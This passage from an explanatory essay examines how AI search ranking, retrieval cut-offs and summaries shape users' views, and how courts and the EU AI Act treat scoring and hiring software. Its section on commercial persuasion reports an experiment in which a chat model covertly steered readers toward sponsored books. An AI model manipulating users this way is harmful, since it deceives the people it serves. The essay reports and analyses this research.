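The software keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. If *k* is 3, the model receives the accusation three times and can truthfully write that three sources report it. The only source that disagrees never reaches the model. Checking the answer against those three sources, as the Munich court expected Google to do, would reveal no error.

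Some tools have a second model read the question alongside each passage and reorder the passages before the final cut. That could move the withdrawal up, but only if the first step sent the second model at least six passages. With a rule that skips passages repeating one already chosen, the top three would be the review, the withdrawal and the general advice. Both the original cut and this rule are mechanical, yet they could leave the user with opposite impressions of the roofer.

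### Who makes each choice

| Choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| Which pages the tool can search | The search company, and site owners who block or license their pages |
| What to search for | The user, and often the model, which can write its own queries |
| Which texts count as similar | The embedding model's developers, through its training examples |
| How many passages to keep, and whether to reorder them or drop copies | The product's engineers |
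| Whether to show a written answer, and where on the page | The search company |

The user controls only part of one row. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes how Google combines a custom version of its Gemini model with its older ranking systems. Google does not publish its criteria for when an overview appears. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared four major platforms and found that they differed substantially in when they searched, what queries they wrote and which websites they favoured.

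### Search order and undecided voters

Research on how the order of search results affects opinions is older than AI search. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the first three, participants used a mock search engine to read about two Australian politicians, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but one group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a balanced order. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

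In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig accepts that biased rankings can shift support between candidates but argues that Epstein and Robertson's measure exaggerates the size of the shift. In their first experiment, a ranking biased toward one candidate raised that candidate's support from 8 to 22 of 34 people, and a ranking biased toward the other raised the other's support from 23 to 24 of another 34. Epstein and Robertson divided the 15 extra supporters by the 31 original ones, which gives 48%. As a share of all 68 participants, the net gain was 22%.

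The most realistic experiment took place in India during the 2014 election, with voters who knew the candidates. The effect was 10.6% by the same measure, and Zweig calculates a net gain of 2% to 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. That could still decide a close election, but it is far below the 80% that Epstein has often quoted. The 80% came from one demographic group, found by searching through many, and such a search can turn up a large effect by chance.

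Epstein's own group has repeated the result several times. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) used the 2015 British election and found a 39.0% increase in the favoured candidate's supporters. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% on three other topics, among people without strong opinions. The 25.0% increase was for artificial intelligence, where the number of people holding the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, or by 13 percentage points. Two of the 2024 paper's three experiments date from 2016.

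In an independent test of how order affects opinions, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), 364 people with mild views saw a single page of ten results on a debated topic, such as whether obesity is a disease. Every page had equal numbers of results for and against, and only their order varied. The order made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds. What they read did seem to matter, since people who opened more supporting pages tended to become more supportive (a correlation of 0.34). That analysis was exploratory, and people who already leaned one way might have chosen matching pages, although the researchers found no sign of this.

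In the experiments by Epstein's group, the first page of results mostly favoured one side, so people who stopped there read mostly that side. Draws and colleagues removed that imbalance and required participants to spend at least two minutes on the page. Together, the studies suggest that order matters mainly because it determines what people read. If so, cutting the list at three should matter more than reordering it, because even a patient reader can't read the passages that were cut.

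### Clicks when an AI summary appears

Readers can make up for a bad selection by opening other pages, but AI summaries make this less common. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025.

| What users did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
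| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Long queries and questions produce summaries more often, and people may behave differently after such searches whether or not a summary appears. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that the differences remained after they accounted for the type of query and each person's habits, but they make no causal claim. They reran the searches in April to see which produced summaries, and they counted a session as over if someone left the browser for only five seconds.

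*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides the causal evidence, from a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some participants, the extension removed AI Overviews without leaving a visible gap. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden, a reduction of 38%. Searches without any click were 33% more likely when the overview was shown. The effect was concentrated in searches where the overview was at the top of the page.

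Hiding the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches. In a later article with slightly updated figures, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. All participants used Chrome on desktop computers, so the results may differ on phones.

Fewer clicks do not necessarily lead to worse decisions. Someone who only wanted to know a shop's opening hours has no reason to read further. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which people had to find the best of several options. Those using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than those using Google and did about as well. But that task had a best answer, which debated topics and matters of taste often lack.

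### One answer or a list of results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether a selective summary changes opinions even when the full set of search results is on the same page. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results emphasising benefits, four emphasising harms and four neutral ones. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that drew on these results but mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

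The summaries contained no new information, yet they moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also changed people's support for regulation, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on it. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its influence on attitudes, but by less than adding the summary had. Participants could not click on the results, and the researchers had told the model to be one-sided, so ordinary summaries may have less influence.

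A written answer may add less when the list of results already favours one side. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), a biased list alone increased the number of people supporting the favoured candidate by 44.1%, and the same list with an answer box increased it by 48.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but people who saw the box opened about a fifth fewer results.

How a tool describes a product can affect purchases more than where it places the product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to receive. They randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

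| How participants searched | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| List with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chat that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chat that tried to persuade them to pick sponsored books | 61.2% |
| Persuasive chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuasive chat that hid its intent | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows was not significant, so replacing the list with a chat changed little on its own. The large effect came from instructing the model to persuade, which an honest search tool would not do. Even then, only 22.3% of participants in that group noticed any bias. The group as a whole was about as willing as the others to keep their books instead of taking a dollar, which suggests the persuasion did not leave them with books they disliked.

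Chat can also narrow a search even when no sponsor is involved. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked people in New York and New Jersey to find a live event they would like to attend, with a chance of winning tickets. Participants searched the same catalogue using ordinary filters, a chat, or both. People with both tools valued their chosen event about 22% more than people with only the chat, who spent 26% longer searching.

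The chat users could not see what kinds of events were available, so they searched too narrowly or asked for things the catalogue did not contain. They also often took one of the first suggestions. Newer models did not improve the results. But people who already had a specific artist, venue or team in mind did just as well with the chat, so the lack of a menu seems to hurt mainly people who are still exploring.

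### How models choose among sources

Language models are sensitive to order too. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly about 76% of the time when that passage came first, but only about 54% when it came tenth, slightly worse than with no passages at all. Newer models handle long inputs better, so these figures are out of date, but the experiment still shows that raising *k* from three to 20 does not guarantee that the model will use the dissenting passage.

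AI search favours different sources for different questions. In Pew's data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in AI summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results. Government sites supplied 6% of the sources in the summaries and 2% of those in ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that, for political queries, AI search cited government sites less often than ordinary search did. Sources with questionable credibility ratings made up 10.6% of those in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. These differences are modest, and only about half of the sources had a rating.

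Business deals may also affect which sources AI summaries cite. Reddit seldom ranks at the top of ordinary results, but *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes that AI Overviews cite it often, following its data-sharing agreement with Google. The agreement may not be the cause, since forum posts may suit the questions people ask.

Writers can adapt their text to be cited more often, a practice called *generative engine optimisation*. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. They rewrote web pages and measured how much of a model's answer drew on them. Adding quotations, statistics and references increased a page's share of the answer by up to 40%, while repeating keywords did little. The search had already found these pages, so the experiment tested how the model writes its answer, not which pages the search finds. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) extends this research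 to visibility in elections. Adding real evidence improves a page, but a model that draws more on pages with statistics may also do so when the statistics are invented. The false review of the roofer, for example, contains an exact sum and a date.

### Is a mechanical ranking a judgment?

The cosine formula compares vectors but doesn't determine them. The withdrawal scored 0.76 because of the training examples that the embedding model's developers chose. Engineers then decided that similarity should determine what the model reads, though they could have given more weight to recent or independent pages. A search company can argue that nobody judged the roofer, because the software only multiplied numbers and sorted the results. But the court in *Snitem* treated a drug check as a medical device function even though it was also mechanical.

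According to PPC Land, the Munich court described an AI Overview as an answer based on the "weighting of the search results" and an evaluation of their content. A list of links also depends on weighting, so weighting alone cannot distinguish an overview from a list. The court in *Anderson v. TikTok* treated a recommendation alone as the platform's own speech.

The best argument for treating ranking as a conduit function is that any usable list needs an order, and no order is neutral. Alphabetical order favours a company called AAA Roofing, date order favours whoever posted last, and random order would bury the useful pages among millions of others. If putting items in order were enough to make a function analytic, compiling a telephone directory would be analytic too, and the distinction between conduit and analytic functions would have little use.

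This shows that a service must use some order, but it could still disclose its reasons for the order, vary it or let the user choose.

**Disclosure** reduced the effect of biased rankings. In the 2017 experiments, a banner warning that the ranking favoured one candidate cut the effect from 39.0% to 22.1%, and using the banner and marking each result cut it to 13.8%. But in the bookshop experiment, labels did not significantly reduce the effect of a persuasive chat. Someone also has to know which way a ranking leans before writing such a banner, and Epstein and colleagues had independent raters score every page first.

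**Varying the order** worked better in the same experiments, but only alternating the two candidates' pages eliminated the effect. Alternating suits an election with two candidates. On the safety of raw milk, alternating between supporters and critics would make the evidence look more evenly divided than it is. A tool could instead pick three of the top six passages at random. The roofer's withdrawal would then appear in half of all answers, but two neighbours who asked the same question could get opposite accounts of the same company.

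**Letting the user choose** shifts part of the judgment to the user, much as a hospital takes on part of it by entering its own limits for blood tests. A user who sorted the passages about the roofer by date would probably see the withdrawal near the top. Allu and Kagan's results suggest that offering filters beside a chat does users little harm, since people with both tools did about as well as people with filters alone. But users who don't suspect that newer information exists will see little reason to sort by date.

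The argument from necessity also applies better to ordering results than to leaving some out, since a list does not have to end after three entries. A short written answer must omit things, but the tool could report that it found ten passages and used three, and link to the other seven. Judging by Pew's figures, few people would open that link, but the roofer could use it to find the missing page and complain.

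## When a person makes the final decision

Companies that sell scores, rankings and recommendations often argue that their software only provides information, because a person makes the final decision. A German credit agency and an American maker of hiring software have both used this defence in legal disputes. Testing the defence requires finding out how much the person's decision depends on the software's output.

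### Four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that software can take over into four stages.

| Stage | What the software does | With the patient's file |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Filters what the person sees | Puts the cardiologist's letter first |
| Analysing information | Combines facts into an assessment | "High risk under a general anaesthetic" |
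| Selecting a decision | Proposes or chooses an action | "Postpone the operation" |
| Acting | Carries the action out | Cancels the booking for the operating theatre |

Retrieval and ranking belong to the first stage and recommendation to the third. Summarisation covers the first and often the second.

Software can do more or less of the work at each stage. When choosing what to do, it might offer several options, choose one unless the person objects, or decide alone. The stages are also partly independent. A program might diagnose a patient and leave the treatment to the doctor, or the doctor might make the diagnosis and the program then automatically choose the treatment.

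The statement that a person makes the final decision describes only the third stage. The surgeon may be completely free to approve or postpone the operation, but if software has filtered the file and assessed the risk, she bases her choice on the results.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments on what happens as software takes over more of a task. Most participants were students, working on simulated tasks in areas such as aviation and process control. The researchers ranked the versions of each task by degree of automation and scored how closely that ranking matched people's performance, from −1 (performance always got worse with more automation) to 1 (it always improved).

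| Performance | All experiments with data | Experiments in which software went from analysing to selecting |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| After it failed and people had to take over | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Both effects were larger once the software began choosing the action. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep better track of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

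The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to come from only two experiments. The failures were also complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than one wrong word in a fluent summary. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

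The meta-analysis gives some support to laws that treat recommendations more strictly than assessments. But software that only gives assessments may still have considerable influence, since a surgeon with no time to open the file may treat an assessment as advice.

### Trained doctors and faulty advice

FDA's independent-review criterion assumes that a professional who can see the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on it. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors resist bad advice. The 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available. One group received recommendations without errors, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

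Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given some faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. This training was not enough to protect them from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. The trial also did not compare the model's advice with a colleague's, and a wrong suggestion from a senior doctor might have misled just as many of them.

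Delaying the advice might help. Shoppers who read the reviews first were less swayed by an AI summary, and a doctor could similarly write down a provisional diagnosis before opening the software's recommendation. The effect may not carry over, since a shopper rating a camera has less knowledge and less at stake than a doctor, but it would be easy to test. Source links are less promising, since few readers open them and the Munich court did not expect them to.

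### A credit score that counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt directly with the claim that a company only provides information. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely someone is to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has.

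A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

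Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If only the lender's refusal was a decision, SCHUFA's calculation fell outside Article 22.

The court held that the score itself was a decision in these circumstances, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

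The judges also wanted to close a gap that could have left OQ without an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. If the score were only preparation, OQ could not require SCHUFA to explain its logic under the rules on automated decisions, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank would have made the decision, but it generally could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

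When the score counts as a decision, Article 22 forbids it unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If one of these exceptions applies, the person still has safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

The ruling depends heavily on how banks use the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that whether the score was a decision was less clear than whether SCHUFA had produced it automatically, and that the court settled this by relying on the referring court's description. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, similarly read the judgment as applying when lenders rely heavily on the scores. The court did not say what share of refusals would be enough. If a bank treats the score as one consideration among several, the agency could fall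 outside Article 22 even though it made the same calculation.

### Applying criteria or taking part in the decision

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew a comparable line for hiring software in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday for discrimination, arguing that its screening tools reproduced employers' biases. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, in one case within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m.

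Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the employment discrimination statutes did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin disagreed at this early stage. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. On Mobley's account, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

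Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that an employer could use a spreadsheet to sort and filter applicants in a discriminatory way without making its vendor the employer's agent. The employer supplies the criterion and the spreadsheet only applies it. Software is used the same way when an employer filters for applicants with a forklift licence, but if the employer asks for the 20 "best" applicants, the software has to work out what "best" means.

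As in *SCHUFA*, part of the reasoning concerned a gap in protection. Lin asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that used the tool without knowing this would not be discriminating intentionally. Without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor had planned it.

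The order establishes which claims Mobley may try to prove, but not what Workday's software did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. Disparate impact claims challenge a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

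In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Workday had objected that its tools affected applicants differently at different employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), she found that being denied the chance to compete on an equal footing was a common injury. Applicants therefore did not have to show at that stage that the software had kept them from getting a particular job.

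Two rulings in 2026 allowed most of the case to proceed. In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software used "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026).

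Workday says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Neither statement fully answers the claims. A tool that treats an unbroken career as a qualification can disadvantage people who have been ill, even if it never receives their medical history. And an employer with full control can choose to interview only the applicants the software ranks highest.

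The parties now dispute how much influence the software had. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November, in which Workday opposed the plaintiffs' proposed nationwide classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of these people. It also argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job.

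This is a serious objection to treating all 15,000 alike. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. To show that the features made no difference, Workday would have to compare how often similar applicants advanced at the two kinds of employer.

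Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The two courts examined software that customers were already using, whereas the EU AI Act requires a provider to assess its system's influence before selling it. The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, and gives providers duties that include risk management and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the listed areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers four kinds of task, and the Act's preamble gives examples.

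| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| Improving the result of work a person has finished | Polishing the language of a drafted document |
| Detecting patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Checking whether a teacher departed from their usual grading |
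| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk in these areas, even if its task fits the table. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, reliability or health. Software that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. SCHUFA's scoring also met the definition of profiling, which nobody in that case disputed.

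The exception for profiling makes the law more predictable, because a provider knows whether its software evaluates people but may not know how customers will use the evaluation. Summaries are harder to classify. A tool that finds every CV mentioning a forklift licence only prepares for an assessment. If the tool also describes an applicant as "experienced, but changes jobs often", it has arguably evaluated the applicant's reliability. A summary that listed the applicant's last five jobs and their dates could give the recruiter the same impression without stating an evaluation.

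The preamble also treats some tasks, such as polishing the language of a finished text, as harmless because they sound mechanical. But even a grammar correction can reverse a premise, as it did in the student's essay on self-driving cars, and the same process could turn "no reason to reject" in a recruiter's notes into a reason to reject. A provider relying on Article 6(3) should therefore have to show that its tool performs the narrow task reliably, not just that the provider intended the task to be narrow.

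The provider makes the first assessment of whether its system is exempt. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that considers its system exempt must document why and register the system before sale. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and dropping this registration requirement, while leaving the four conditions unchanged. Without registration, regulators would find it harder to learn which companies had exempted themselves.

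### What an influence test catches

A law based on influence can cover steering that tests of change and authorship do not. When software ranks the cardiologist's letter last, the influence test depends on whether the surgeon would have decided differently with the letter at the top. The test also covers a summary that uses only true facts to send more patients to a particular clinic.

The court in *SCHUFA* looked at what banks usually did with low scores, which makes its test harder to evade with a token human decision. Suppose a bank employee clicks "confirm" two seconds after each automated refusal. That might satisfy a rule that only required a human to be involved. Under the court's test, adding the employee would change little if the refusals stayed the same.

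The main difficulty is that a provider's duties can depend on its customers' behaviour. Suppose a provider sells the same software to two employers, and it produces the same ranking of 500 job applicants for each. One employer's recruiter reads only the first 20 applications, while the other's reads all 500 and uses the ranking only to decide where to start. The applicant ranked 300th has no chance with the first employer but a reasonable one with the second.

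A provider often shapes what a recruiter does, though it can fairly object to owing duties just because the recruiter is in a hurry. If the screen shows 20 names at a time and has a button for rejecting everyone else, the provider can expect people to press it. If the screen opens with unranked applications and the recruiter has to ask for a ranking, heavy reliance is more clearly the employer's choice. A law could make the provider responsible for reliance it encouraged or should have foreseen, and the employer responsible for the rest.

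The standard can also discourage providers from studying how customers use their products. A provider that discovers heavy reliance might acquire new duties, while one that never looks can claim ignorance. Asking what the provider should have foreseen reduces the advantage of not looking.

Users tend to rely more on an accurate tool than on a poor one, because they learn that it is usually right. Its rare mistakes will therefore affect more people, which is a good reason to supervise the tool but not to treat reliance on it as misconduct. A doctor who rejected half of a reliable tool's recommendations just to show independence would harm patients.

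### Who could measure reliance, and when

People can agree with software without being influenced by it, so how often they follow it is not enough to show its influence. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. To learn what the scores changed, we need to know how many of those applicants the bank would have refused without them.

| | Refusals with the score shown | Refusals with the score hidden | Difference |
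|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 96 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 56 |
| Bank B | 96 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 6 |

The score largely decides the outcome at bank A. At bank B, staff would have refused most of the same people because of their income or existing debts. Influence can be written as a difference between two probabilities for comparable applicants:

influence = *P*(refusal | score shown) − *P*(refusal | score hidden)

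Both banks refuse in almost all cases, and the court in *SCHUFA* relied on that pattern. The court had no comparison with decisions made while the scores were hidden, and someone like OQ would find it difficult to meet a legal test that required one. But a court that looks only at whether decisions agree with scores may treat bank B's score as decisive even though it changed only six decisions in 100.

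A bank could run this comparison by hiding the scores of randomly chosen applicants until an employee had made a provisional decision. With 500 low-scoring applicants in the hidden group, the margin of error around a refusal rate of 90% would be less than three percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 96%. The employee could then see the score before making the final decision, so the bank would not have to lend without it. But staff who knew about the test might think harder than usual, which would make the score look less influential than it normally is.

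The credit agency could not do this alone, because it supplies the score but does not control what the bank's employees see. A company that hosts the whole application process could record whether a feature was on, which applications the recruiter opened and how far down the list the recruiter read. These records could settle much of the current dispute over which applicants Workday's features scored, though they would not prove why someone rejected an applicant.

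The people affected have the least evidence. Mobley could infer from a rejection in the middle of the night that the process was automated, but he could not see his score or anyone else's. Regulators could demand the records, although they may have little reason to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, supported Mobley's case early on. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

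In medicine, hiding a warning from a doctor to measure reliance could injure the patient. Researchers can measure it more safely, before a hospital uses a product, by planting errors in written cases, as in the Pakistani trial. This also helps distinguish justified trust from excessive trust. If doctors accept 95% of a tool's recommendations, they may be careless or the tool may be good. Accepting most of the recommendations that researchers know to be wrong shows that they rely on it too much. A hospital would need to repeat the test, because the results can become outdated as doctors gain experience with the tool or the maker updates it.

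Courts usually learn about reliance long after providers need to know their duties. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. Mobley sued in February 2023, and the parties are still arguing about whom the software scored. A workable rule would presume influence from features a regulator can see before sale, such as a score for each person or a ranked list that hides everyone below a cut-off. A provider that disagreed could then produce measurements from actual customers, which it can obtain much more easily than a rejected applicant can.
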